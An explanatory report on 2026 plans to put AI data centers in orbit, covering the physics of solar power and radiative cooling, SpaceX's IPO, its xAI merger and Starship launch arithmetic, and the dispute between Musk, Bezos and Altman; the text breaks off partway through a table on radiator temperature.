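# Data centers in space: how technology leaders divided in 2026

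## What was said in April 2026, and what a data center in space is

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of linked satellites, that carries artificial intelligence (AI) chips and runs them on solar power to do computing work that companies usually do in buildings on Earth. Several technology companies proposed such systems in 2025 and 2026, mainly because AI needs more electricity than power grids can quickly supply. On April 1, 2026, one of them, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company SpaceX, filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Lipschultz and Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX has filed confidentially for IPO ahead of AI rivals*, reported that the sale could raise up to $75 billion and value the company at more than $1.75 trillion. The record for a stock market debut was the $29 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019.

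A confidential filing lets a company hear the regulator's comments and make changes before investors see anything, so the April figures came from unnamed people who knew the plan. SpaceX made its prospectus public only in May (Nusca, 2026), and until then the press relied mostly on Musk's own pitch. He told an audience in March that "you're power constrained on Earth," whereas in space "it's always sunny," according to Michigan Public's *Big tech's next move is to put data centers in space* (2026).

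News coverage soon presented the plan as a contest between people. In *Tech billionaires want to put data centers in space*, a Business Insider article of April 3, Thomas put Musk and Jeff Bezos on one side and Sam Altman on the other, drawing on an analyst at CSET, a Georgetown University research center. Bezos founded Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin; Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The same day, The Next Web's *Musk wants a million data centre satellites* (2026) compared Musk's million satellites with 51,600 for Bezos and reported scientists' doubts about both. On April 15, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *The Bezos-Musk space rivalry is shooting for the moon* that the winner would dominate the future of AI infrastructure.

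### Who spoke first

All of these people had taken their positions before SpaceX filed. Altman called the idea "ridiculous" at an event in New Delhi on February 20, 2026. Business Insider ran the story at the time, and Business News Orange County's *Sam Altman says Elon Musk's idea of putting data centers in space* (2026) is a repost from the following day. He was speaking of "the current landscape", and Fox Business' *Altman calls Musk's space data center plans 'ridiculous'* quotes his next sentence, "It will make sense someday." He was responding to SpaceX's application for up to one million satellites, not to the share sale that made headlines in April. SpaceX had applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies.

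Musk took up the idea fairly late. When he began promoting it in posts on X, Wingfield and Weinberg noted that Bezos and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had believed in it for some time, and that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had also joined in. Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026) reports Bezos's forecast, and Fortune (2026) reports Musk's best-known one, made at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Beals (2025), *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, sets out Google's design. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), an independent cost study, and IBM's *One giant leap for AI* are the sources for the two announcements of March 2026.

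| Date | Who | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Jeff Bezos | Data centers of gigawatt scale will operate in orbit | Axios |
| November 4, 2025 | Google | Announces Project Suncatcher, with two prototype satellites due by early 2027 | Beals |
| January 2026 | Elon Musk | Space will be the cheapest place for AI in two years, "maybe three at the latest" | Fortune |
| February 20, 2026 | Sam Altman | "Ridiculous" for now, sensible someday | Fox Business |
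| March 2026 | Nvidia | Announces a computing module for use in space | Forethought |
| March 2026 | Blue Origin | Applies to fly nearly 52,000 satellites | IBM |
| April 1, 2026 | SpaceX | Files confidentially to sell shares | Lipschultz and Ludlow |

### From sunlight to an answer

Above the atmosphere, each square meter facing the sun receives about 1.36 kilowatts of sunlight, and solar cells convert part of that into electricity. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers, estimates the solar power of one of SpaceX's internet satellites. It assumes that cells cover 90% of the panel and convert 22% of the light, which gives roughly 270 watts per square meter, or 28 kilowatts from an array of 105 square meters.

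A computing satellite needs much more power. SpaceX has proposed one that supplies 120 kilowatts to its chips. *Space AI Infrastructure* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the demand of a single rack, or cabinet, of Nvidia processors. Under Google's assumptions, the chips alone would need about 450 square meters of solar panels. The International Space Station, the largest power producer now in space, averages around 100 kilowatts.

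The chips turn almost all of this electricity into heat, which is harder to get rid of in orbit than in a building. Although space is cold, it has no air or water to carry the heat away, so a satellite can only shed it as infrared light. Pipes carry the heat from the chips to large panels called radiators, which emit it into space. The amount emitted rises with a radiator's area and very steeply with its temperature, but a larger radiator is heavier, and the chips limit how hot it can run. Matthew Buckley, a physicist at Rutgers University, told The Intercept (2026) that operators would spend "incredible amounts of money to keep them from melting". Forethought expected cooling to be much less of a burden, estimating the equipment at 2–5% of total cost, but it assumed lightweight radiators that nobody has yet flown at the necessary size.

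In the network that Wang and colleagues describe, a customer's request goes by radio to the nearest communications satellite, then over laser links between satellites to a gateway satellite, which divides the work among the satellites that hold the chips. The answer returns piece by piece while the model is still producing it. If the communications satellite moves out of range before the answer is complete, another takes over the delivery, and the model does not have to start again.

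Google's design would use radio to communicate with the ground in a pilot project and lasers later. Lasers carry more data, but atmospheric turbulence disturbs the beam, and a ground station must track a satellite moving quickly across the sky. Even so, NASA's TBIRD experiment sent data by laser from low orbit to the ground at 200 gigabits per second in 2023.

Designers of data centers on Earth can largely take for granted steady power, active cooling, interchangeable machines and a network that is always on. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that none of these carries over to orbit unchanged. It also reports measurements from BUPT-1, a Chinese research satellite, where heat and available energy limited how much computing the onboard processors could do.

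Technicians also can't visit a data center in orbit to repair it. At a building in Ashburn, Virginia, owned by the data center company DataBank, outside technicians come in "every single day", its manager told Michigan Public. Google's researchers think the simplest substitute is to launch spare chips along with the working ones, but this adds mass to a system whose economics depend on keeping mass low.

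### The dawn-dusk orbit and the factor of eight

Most satellites in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground, pass through Earth's shadow on every circuit. A data center on such an orbit would have to carry heavy batteries or leave its chips idle while in shadow. A dawn-dusk orbit runs close to both poles and follows the line between day and night, so the Sun is always off to one side and the solar panels stay lit almost all the time.

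The day-night line turns as Earth travels around the Sun, so an orbit with a fixed orientation would gradually move into shadow. But Earth bulges at the equator, and the bulge's gravity slowly rotates the plane of a satellite's orbit. At the right combination of height and tilt, the plane turns 360 degrees a year, a little under one degree a day, which keeps the orbit on the day-night line.

Wang and colleagues put the usual height of a dawn-dusk orbit at 700 to 1,200 km, and Google's example is at 650 km. A signal takes at least 4.7 milliseconds to travel up to 700 km and back, and at least 8 milliseconds for 1,200 km. A satellite at 35,786 km, where many broadcasting satellites orbit, would also have abundant sunlight, but the round trip would take about 240 milliseconds. The dawn-dusk orbit sacrifices very little sunlight and adds very little delay, although delays to some places on the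 ground are longer because the satellites keep to one track.

Google's claim about energy depends on this orbit. A square meter that faces the Sun continuously receives about 11,900 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a year. One eighth of that is about 1,500, a reasonable yearly total for a panel in the middle latitudes after losses to night, cloud, low winter sun and the atmosphere. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also make the comparison with the middle latitudes, and they write "up to". Beals's public announcement kept the "up to" but shortened the comparison to a panel "on earth".

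Forethought estimates that the advantage over a good solar site on the ground is three to five times. This number is more useful to a company deciding where to build, since nobody who wanted cheap solar power would choose an average location. Neither ratio accounts for costs, and how much of the advantage remains depends on the price per kilogram of launching the panel into orbit.

### Training and inference

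AI companies use their chips for two kinds of work, training and inference. To train a model, thousands of chips process an enormous dataset together and constantly exchange intermediate results, so a slow connection delays all of them. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Requests are largely independent of each other, and a satellite that can hold the whole model can answer them alone.

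Links between satellites are slow compared with those used for training on the ground. Each chip in Google's ground clusters exchanges hundreds of gigabits per second with its neighbors, while commercial laser links carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second for a whole satellite connection. Google wants about 10,000 gigabits per second. Its researchers calculate that ordinary data center optics could reach that speed if the satellites fly close together, because the amount of light that arrives falls with the square of the distance. They have reached 800 gigabits per second in each direction in a laboratory test.

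Distance also adds delay, even in inference, once a model is too large for one satellite. Wang and colleagues consider satellites spaced evenly around an orbit at an altitude of 800 km, about 4,900 km apart. A language model produces one token, a fragment of a word, at each step. For each token, data must cross the gap between satellites at least once, which takes 16.4 milliseconds. This limits a single answer to about 60 tokens per second, no matter how fast the chips are. At a separation of 2 km, the crossing takes 6.7 microseconds, about as long as it would inside a building. This is why Google plans tight formations, with 81 satellites inside a circle of 1 km radius in its worked example.

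Radiation adds to the difference. After testing its chips in a proton beam, Google estimated that radiation in orbit would silently corrupt about one inference in three million, which its researchers consider probably acceptable. They leave open how such errors would affect a training run, where one wrong number can affect every later computation. Forethought expects orbital data centers to handle only inference, at least in their early years, in which case the largest training clusters would stay on the ground even if a constellation succeeded.

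### What a gigawatt means

AI companies describe their data centers by electrical power because chips change every year and the companies often cannot get enough electricity. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, which is what 10,000 International Space Stations would generate, or what about 77 buildings like DataBank's 13-megawatt data center in Ashburn would use. Forethought puts the cost of computing hardware for one gigawatt at $25.6 billion, excluding power, cooling, the building and launch.

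Each satellite would have 120 kilowatts for its chips, so one gigawatt would take more than 8,300 satellites. SpaceX's proposed constellation of one million would generate 120 gigawatts, according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). That is roughly the average power the International Energy Agency expects all the world's data centers to use by the end of the decade, which is about 114 gigawatts, or nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year.

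### When it pays, and who pays until then

The people quoted in April disagreed about when computing in orbit will become cheaper than computing on the ground, and about who should pay for it until then. Few of them thought it was physically impossible.

Musk's date is 2028 or 2029. Deutsche Bank, cited in CNN's *Elon Musk’s bold new plan to put AI in orbit* (2026), expects near-parity only "well into the 2030s". Altman does not expect orbital data centers to matter at scale this decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman defends AI’s resource consumption and ridicules Musk’s plan* (2026). Google's researchers think launch prices could fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, when launching a kilowatt of capacity would cost about as much per year as a kilowatt of power on the ground. Forethought estimates three to five years from May 2026, which is closer to Musk's date, but only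 if Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket, stays on schedule. Olivier de Weck, a professor of astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considers even a 100-megawatt facility feasible, but "certainly not in three years". The forecasts vary widely partly because the forecasters had to guess the price of flights on a rocket still in development.

The second question matters more the longer the wait. Musk's answer is to raise money from the public by selling shares in SpaceX. The company's revenue was heading for nearly $20 billion in 2026, most of it from launches and internet service, so a $75 billion sale would raise close to four years' revenue at once. SpaceX was considering reserving up to 30% of the shares for small investors, who would put up as much as $22.5 billion. Google has so far committed to two prototypes, built with the satellite company Planet. Altman would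 rather see the money go into capacity on the ground. Nvidia can sell chips to both camps. *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the company announced a server for SpaceX's satellites on December 1, 2026.

Start-ups depend on private investors, and their risk is also tied to SpaceX's. Philip Johnston runs Starcloud, which has already flown an Nvidia chip in orbit. He has told his backers, "If you don't think Starship's going to work, don't invest in us."

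## Musk: SpaceX's plan and the arithmetic behind it

Elon Musk's argument for putting data centers in orbit starts from a shortage of electricity on the ground. On February 2, 2026, in a memo announcing that SpaceX had bought his AI company xAI, he wrote that global electricity demand for AI "cannot be met with terrestrial solutions, even in the near term". The full sentence, which the investor DFJ Growth quotes in *xAI joins SpaceX to Accelerate Humanity’s Future*, says that demand cannot be met this way without hardship for communities and the environment. His claim is therefore as much about what people living near data centers will tolerate as about what utilities can build.

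SpaceX gave investors figures to support this in its prospectus, the document in which a company going public sets out its plans and risks. The June 1 version, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), reports that US electricity generation grew by only 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, when China's grew about twice as fast. These figures are weak evidence of a hard limit, because utilities build for the demand they expect, and US demand was nearly flat for most of those years. The wait for a grid connection, which the investor research firm Sacra puts at three to five years in *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, is better evidence.

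SpaceX also told investors that a solar panel in space can generate more than five times as much energy as one of the same size on the ground. That figure falls between Forethought's three to five times and Google's "up to" eight. SpaceX plans to use Sun-synchronous orbits, which include the dawn-dusk orbit, and expects each additional unit of energy to cost very little once a satellite is in orbit.

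Other companies could make the same case about sunlight, but they would need someone to launch their satellites. SpaceX has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit in each year since 2023. It also has about 9,600 internet satellites in its Starlink network, which would carry requests and answers between the computing satellites and the ground. SpaceX told investors that, with mass production and laser links in place, it had "already solved the hardest part" of developing a computing satellite. Starlink has not tested cooling for a satellite full of AI chips, which is the new part.

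SpaceX's speed at building data centers on the ground complicates the argument from scarcity. It brought the first cluster of chips at Colossus online in 122 days, inside the shell of an existing factory, and the first cluster at Colossus II in 91 days. It cites an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on a new site. A company that builds this quickly has less reason than its competitors to build in space. But the two Colossus sites together provide about one gigawatt, and Musk wants to add 100 gigawatts a year.

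### A customer inside the company

The merger with xAI created a company reportedly worth $1.25 trillion, according to Scientific American. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had bought the social network X in March 2025. Musk already controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so the deal mainly changed who paid for what.

SpaceX now owns an AI developer, which helps the orbital plan mainly by supplying demand. A rocket company on its own would have to persuade AI developers to trust their work to satellites that nobody had yet operated at scale. SpaceX can tell its own developer, which needs computing power, to use them first. Sacra calls this "captive" demand, which would support the satellites until the large cloud companies became interested.

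SpaceX has created demand for its own rockets before. Its reusable Falcon rockets could fly more often than outside customers needed, and Starlink gave them thousands of satellites to launch. TechRepublic's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Merges With xAI in $1.25T Deal* credits Starlink with making Falcon fly often, and reports that SpaceX expects its satellites to do the same for Starship. Starlink eventually outgrew the launch business. In 2025 the segment built around Starlink earned $4.4 billion in operating income on revenue of $11.4 billion, while the launch segment lost $657 million on revenue of $4.1 billion.

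Starlink is an imperfect comparison, though, because it often had no good competitor on the ground. Many of its customers are in rural and remote places where laying cable is too expensive. An orbital data center would sell the same product as a data center in Virginia or Tennessee, to customers who mostly do not care where the chips are. xAI can guarantee demand for the satellites, but that does not make them cheaper. If computing costs more in orbit, SpaceX will pay the difference to run Grok, and its AI segment already lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025.

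xAI can also move only some of its work. SpaceX names inference as the kind of job its satellites would do, and about 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features in early 2026. The company was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II.

### One million tonnes a year

Musk's memo contains a calculation that SpaceX later repeated to investors. If the company launches one million tonnes of satellites a year, and each tonne supplies 100 kilowatts of computing power, it adds 100 million kilowatts, or 100 gigawatts, every year.

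The number of flights follows from dividing the target by what one flight carries:

flights per year = target power ÷ (tonnes per flight × power per tonne)

The current version of Starship, V3, is designed to lift 100 tonnes and return both of its stages for reuse. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, a full load is 10 megawatts, somewhat less than the 13-megawatt building in Ashburn. Launching one gigawatt would take 100 such flights. The table also includes an illustrative case in which a satellite achieves only half the intended power per tonne.

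| Payload per flight | Power per tonne | Power per flight | Flights a year for 100 GW | Flights a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 100 kW | 10 MW | 10,000 | 27 |
| 200 tonnes | 100 kW | 20 MW | 5,000 | 14 |
| 100 tonnes | 50 kW | 5 MW | 20,000 | 55 |
| 200 tonnes | 50 kW | 10 MW | 10,000 | 27 |

Musk's memo described hourly launches carrying 200 tonnes each, or about 1.75 million tonnes a year. Before V3 had flown, Sacra also put its payload at more than 200 tonnes. SpaceX's prospectus gave V3 a payload of 100 tonnes and reserved 200 tonnes for "future generations" of the rocket. With the current rocket, the plan therefore needs 10,000 flights a year, or one every 53 minutes.

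SpaceX made 165 orbital flights in 2025, more than any other company or country. Ten thousand flights would be about 60 times as many. The gap in mass is wider, because a Falcon 9 can lift at most about 23 tonnes, and only if SpaceX does not recover the booster. At that limit, all 165 flights would have carried about 3,800 tonnes. SpaceX launched approximately 7,400 tonnes from its founding to March 2026, and the plan calls for about 135 times that amount every year.

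Satellite production would need a similar increase. At 120 kilowatts per satellite, adding 100 gigawatts a year would take about 833,000 satellites, or 2,300 a day. SpaceX would have to build the equivalent of its whole Starlink network about every four days, and it would use up the million satellites in its license application in about 14 months. The company does expect to manufacture satellites in numbers comparable to the car industry's.

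The assumed power per tonne affects the result as much as the flight rate does, but it receives less attention. A satellite with 120 kilowatts for its chips would have to weigh no more than 1.2 tonnes, including solar panels, radiators, chips, lasers and structure. Whether AI1, the first design SpaceX has shown, can meet that limit depends mainly on heat.

The calculation also leaves out the chips. At Forethought's price of $25.6 billion per gigawatt, computing hardware for 100 gigawatts would cost about $2.6 trillion. SpaceX hopes to lower that cost by making its own chips. In March 2026 it announced Terafab, a chip-making project with Tesla, which Musk also runs. The chipmaker Intel joined in April. The long-term goal is to produce one terawatt, or 1,000 gigawatts, of computing hardware a year. As of June, SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework, with no schedule and no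 commitment to spend.

Musk is considering far more than 100 gigawatts. Telecompetitor reported that in the memo he saw a way to launch one terawatt a year from Earth. On the same assumptions, that would take 50,000 flights of 200 tonnes a year, or about one every ten and a half minutes. In its prospectus, SpaceX instead linked growth on this scale to a base on the Moon.

### What SpaceX told investors

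SpaceX states in its prospectus that it expects to begin deploying the satellites "as early as 2028". It gives no date for its goal of 100 gigawatts a year, and warns that the timeline for reaching both that goal and the launch rate it requires "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

Reuters had seen an earlier draft of SpaceX's IPO filing in April. Its report, published in The Star as *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), quoted SpaceX's statement that its orbital computing work relies on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability". Other outlets treated this as a reversal. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* contrasted the statement with Musk's remark in Davos three months earlier that AI in space was a "no-brainer".

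The warning alone is not strong evidence that SpaceX doubts the plan. US securities law requires companies to disclose risks, and, as Reuters noted, doing so protects them from later lawsuits. SpaceX used nearly the same words about a lunar economy and about carrying people to Mars. SpaceX's decision not to give a target year for the 100-gigawatt goal is more informative to investors, because its lawyers could have covered a date with the usual caution about forecasts, as they did for 2028.

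SpaceX listed Starship delays first in its summary of risks. It said that failing to develop the rocket at scale or fly it often enough would hold back its new internet satellites, mobile phone service and orbital computing.

The size of the possible market was the figure that SpaceX presented most boldly. It estimated $28.5 trillion, which it called the largest such opportunity "in human history". Orbital computing has no line of its own in this estimate:

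| Part of the estimate | Size |
|---|---|
| AI applications for businesses | $22.7 trillion |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion |
| Internet and mobile service | $1.6 trillion |
| AI subscriptions for consumers | $760 billion |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion |
| Space | $370 billion |

Data centers, on the ground or in orbit, fit best under AI infrastructure, which is about 8% of SpaceX's market estimate. Most of the rest is software that businesses might buy from any AI company. The estimate covers what all sellers together could earn outside China and Russia. SpaceX's 2025 revenue was $18.7 billion, less than 0.1% of that amount. At Forethought's price, hardware for one year of the 100-gigawatt plan would cost more than SpaceX's figure for the AI infrastructure market.

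Musk's pay also depends on the plan. He holds about 302 million restricted shares that vest only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and completes data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year, a thousand times the 100-gigawatt goal. Another billion shares depend on a Mars colony of at least one million people.

### The share sale and the money

SpaceX went public in June 2026 (ABC News, *SpaceX's 1st Starship test flight since going public is set to launch*, 2026). It had aimed to raise $75 billion, as reported in April.

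In its summary of the offering, SpaceX said it would spend the proceeds on AI computing infrastructure, launch sites and rockets, larger satellite constellations, and general corporate purposes. It did not say how much each would get, and "AI computing infrastructure" covers buildings in Tennessee as well as satellites, so buyers of the shares could not tell from the summary how much SpaceX would spend on projects in orbit. Shareholders also cannot easily redirect the money afterward, because Musk's shares carry ten votes each and give him control.

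Past spending is a better guide. In the first three months of 2026, SpaceX spent $10.1 billion on capital investments, more than twice its revenue for the quarter. About three quarters of that went to the AI segment, which was not yet building satellites. SpaceX spent $1.1 billion on rockets and launch sites.

Even if the sale raised the intended $75 billion, it would not pay for much of the orbital plan. At Forethought's price, that would buy the computing hardware for about three gigawatts and leave nothing for satellites or launches. The money could instead pay for Starship's development and the first satellites, but continuing the plan would then require more outside capital or revenue from the project itself.

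### Musk's dates and the company's dates

Musk has usually given earlier dates than the company's filings. Some of his dates are for when orbit becomes cheaper than the ground, and others are for how much SpaceX will have launched. Ex Terra's *SpaceX Acquires xAI to Build Space-Based AI Data Centers* reports that the merger announcement repeated the two to three years he had given in Davos. In August, on SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company, he said he expected "at least one flight a day" about a year later, according to Wall (2026) in *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month (and catch it, too)*. He also claimed that month that SpaceX would reach 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

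| Date of statement | Who | Forecast | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Musk, in Davos | Space is the cheapest place for AI | Early 2028 to early 2029 |
| February 2026 | Musk, merger announcement | The same, in two to three years | Early 2028 to early 2029 |
| June 2026 | SpaceX, prospectus | Deployment of computing satellites begins | 2028 at the earliest |
| June 2026 | SpaceX, prospectus | 100 GW added per year | No date |
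| August 2026 | Musk, earnings call | At least one Starship flight a day | About August 2027 |
| August 2026 | Musk | 10 GW | End of 2027 |
| 2026 | SpaceX's finance chief | First computing satellite | 2027 |

Some of these dates are hard to reconcile. The prospectus puts the start of deployment at about the time Musk expects orbit to have become the cheapest option. For both dates to be right, the first satellites would have to be cheaper than data centers on the ground almost immediately, before SpaceX had learned from building and running them.

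The 10-gigawatt claim is even harder to reconcile with the schedule. The finance chief expects the first satellite in 2027, and reaching 10 gigawatts by the end of that year would take about 83,000 satellites of 120 kilowatts each. Launching them with V3 would take 1,000 flights. If Starship does reach one flight a day in August 2027, it would make about 150 flights by the end of the year, enough for 1.5 gigawatts if all of them carried only computing satellites. If the 10 gigawatts is instead a yearly rate, it would still require almost three flights a day. Either version depends on Starship flying far more often than Musk's minimum forecast for that summer.

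SpaceX has been better at keeping its more modest promises. Starship started delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026, as the company had told investors it would.

### Starship's flights so far

Starship has a booster, called Super Heavy, and an upper stage, called the ship, that carries the payload. SpaceX first launched the full rocket in 2023 and kept its first 13 test flights below orbit. V3 first flew on the twelfth, in May 2026. The thirteenth launched on July 24, eight days after an engine problem stopped the first attempt just after ignition. Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026) reported that the booster came down on target off the Texas coast but hit the water hard.

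Starship first reached orbit on September 28, on Flight 14. It released 26 of SpaceX's new Starlink V3 internet satellites and splashed down north of Hawaii after three hours, according to Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth; rocket splashes down north of Hawaii* (2026). In early August, SpaceX had hoped to fly the mission by the end of that month and catch the ship at the launch site. The flight came about a month late, and SpaceX put off the catch until the next flight.

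That catch came on November 14. Flight 15 had lifted off from Texas the previous afternoon and released another 26 satellites. After 14 orbits and 22.5 hours, the ship flew back to the launch tower, which closed two mechanical arms around it. Boyle (2026), in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*, notes that the arms had caught three boosters before, but never a ship returning from orbit. The catch showed that the ship, the hardest stage to recover, could survive reentry and return to the pad.

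SpaceX had planned to catch both stages on Flight 15, which it has never done on one flight. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) reported that the booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico instead. Boyle cites SpaceX's explanation that an alarm in the fuel system made the booster turn away, but Greenwood (2026), in *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*, writes that the booster's engines stopped too early and left it badly placed for a catch. SpaceX was still investigating.

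Greenwood points out that after recovering a ship, SpaceX must also examine the heat shield, engines and other systems before flying it again. According to *Elon Musk is already planning a bigger Starship* (Gene, 2026), the ship could fly again within weeks. The number of ships SpaceX needs depends on this turnaround time. At 27 flights a day, it would need about 570 ships if each took three weeks between flights, but fewer than 30 if each took a day.

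Falcon 9 is the closest precedent for how quickly Starship's flight rate could grow. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in 2015 and was reusing boosters routinely by 2017, but did not reach 165 flights in a year until 2025. Starship could grow faster because each Falcon 9 flight uses a new upper stage, while Starship is supposed to need no new hardware. Even if Starship reached 165 flights a year in one year instead of eight, it would fly less than once every two days.

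The payloads have also been partial. SpaceX expects one Starship to carry up to 60 of the new Starlink satellites, but the two orbital flights carried 26 each. SpaceX is preparing a larger version, V4. Musk said after the catch that it would be about 70 meters long, some 40% longer than the present ship, and would hold over 60% more propellant (Wall, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX’s Starship, already the largest rocket on Earth*). A bigger ship is the most likely way to reach the 200-tonne loads in Musk's memo, but SpaceX will have to prove it in flight, as it did V3.

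The computing satellites will also have to share Starship with SpaceX's internet and mobile phone satellites and with NASA, which is counting on the rocket to land astronauts on the Moon from 2028. Each lunar mission is expected to take several launches, because the ship must refuel in orbit, which SpaceX has yet to master. The company is preparing launch sites in Florida and Louisiana to add to the one in Texas.

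### Ground revenue and the bet on orbit

While SpaceX prepares to put data centers in orbit, it earns its AI revenue on the ground, partly from its competitors. In May 2026 it agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The prospectus lists about 325,000 Nvidia processors at Colossus and Colossus II, for which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after a lower rate in May and June 2026. Colossus is in Memphis, Tennessee, according to a Reuters photo caption in Particle.news' *SpaceX S-1 Centers IPO on AI Ambitions*.

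*SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, overtaking Starlink's. It had been $818 million in the first quarter. At the full contract rate, Anthropic's rent would account for about half of the third-quarter figure. The article also mentions a reported deal with Google. None of that quarter's revenue can have come from orbital computing, because SpaceX's first computing satellite is not due until 2027.

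These rentals show that computing power on the ground is scarce, as Musk argues, because Anthropic would hardly pay a competitor $15 billion a year if it could easily get the same capacity elsewhere. But they also weaken the idea that xAI alone could use all of a constellation's capacity, because SpaceX told investors that it had enough left over for its own models.

For an AI lab with its own launcher, Musk's position means spending on rockets and satellites now, expecting power on the ground to stay scarce for years. If power does stay scarce, competitors that wait would have to buy launches from SpaceX or rent its satellites. SpaceX's ground business helps pay for this, but if utilities and builders catch up with demand, rents at Colossus will fall just as the case for orbit weakens. The income could also end sooner, since either SpaceX or Anthropic can now cancel the lease on 90 days'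 notice.

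## The SpaceX satellite and the problem of heat

SpaceX showed the first design for its computing satellites, AI1, in a video on June 8, 2026, the week of its share sale. Musk called it "a draft version of Version One", according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). With its solar arrays unfolded, AI1 is 70 meters across, slightly wider than a Boeing 747, and 20 meters tall. It will fly at about 600 km in a Sun-synchronous orbit, as part of the constellation SpaceX now calls Starmind.

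Each satellite carries roughly one rack of processors. Musk compared the payload to Nvidia's GB300 rack, which draws about 140 kilowatts on the ground, according to Kenney (2026) in *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload*. The processors sit in a module that can take any manufacturer's chips, and by August SpaceX had chosen Nvidia's, according to Hively (2026) in *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project*. Because AI1 reaches the ground through laser links to Starlink, it doesn't need the complicated antennas of an internet satellite, and Musk calls it "much simpler than a Starlink satellite".

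SpaceX gives two power figures because chips do not draw a constant amount. Ian Dahl, its director of satellite engineering, said that the company chose a peak of 150 kilowatts and knew from xAI's experience that this could support an average of 120. SpaceX has since enlarged the design. Jin (2026), in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, a Russian report of October 2, gives the newer figures:

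| | June 2026 | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak power | 150 kW | About 250 kW, with help from batteries |
| Average power | 120 kW | 160–210 kW |
| Solar arrays | 150 kW | More than 250 kW |
| Span | 70 m | More than 75 m |

On the June figures, chips running at their peak would have used the arrays' entire output, leaving nothing for pumps, lasers and thrusters. Musk said the new arrays would produce about 20% more power than the International Space Station. He was comparing them with the station's output in full sunlight, about 200 kilowatts. The station averages about half that, partly because it spends much of each orbit in Earth's shadow.

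### Why a cold vacuum does not cool chips

A vacuum insulates, which is why a vacuum flask keeps coffee hot. A satellite can lose heat only by giving off infrared light, and how much it gives off depends on its own temperature. Cold surroundings send very little heat back, but they do not make the satellite give off heat any faster.

SpaceX's *Starmind* page is more optimistic. It says that "heat radiates freely into the vacuum of space" and that the satellites need about a tenth as much power for cooling as a data center on the ground. The second claim is plausible, since AI1 has pumps but no chillers, fans or cooling towers. However, saving this electricity requires SpaceX to launch a large radiator.

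Physicists calculate the heat that a surface radiates with the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

P = εσAT⁴

- P is the power radiated, in watts.
- ε (epsilon) is the emissivity, which runs from 0 for a surface that emits nothing to 1 for a perfect emitter. Good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.
- σ (sigma) is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.
- A is the area of the emitting surface, in square meters.
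- T is the surface temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.

A radiator at 330 K (57 °C) with an emissivity of 0.9 sheds 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 330⁴, or about 605 watts, per square meter of surface. A flat panel radiates from both sides, so each square meter of panel sheds about 1,210 watts. The satellite therefore needs about 124 square meters of panel to shed 150 kilowatts.

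The radiator would have to be somewhat larger than this because it also absorbs heat. The design study *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) allows for 24 watts of infrared from Earth for every 408 watts from the chips, which would raise the required area from 124 square meters to about 131. Direct sunlight would add more heat. If a radiator absorbed a fifth of the sunlight that hit it, turning one side to the Sun would add about 270 watts per square meter, over a fifth of what the panel can shed. AI1 avoids most of this by holding its radiator "knife-edge to the sun", which is easy in a dawn-dusk orbit because the Sun stays off to one side.

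SpaceX's numbers are consistent with the law. AI1 has a 110-square-meter radiator designed to shed about 1,400 watts per square meter from its two faces, or 154 kilowatts in all. To radiate that much with an emissivity of 0.9, its surface would have to average about 69 °C. At the sustained load of 120 kilowatts, 48 °C would be enough, a difference that matters because of the chips.

### How hot the radiator can run

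The heat a panel radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a modestly hotter panel can be much smaller. The table gives the panel area needed to shed 150 kilowatts from both sides at an emissivity of 0.9, not counting any heat the panel absorbs.

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per side | Panel area for 150 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C (293 K) | 377 W/m² | 199 m² |
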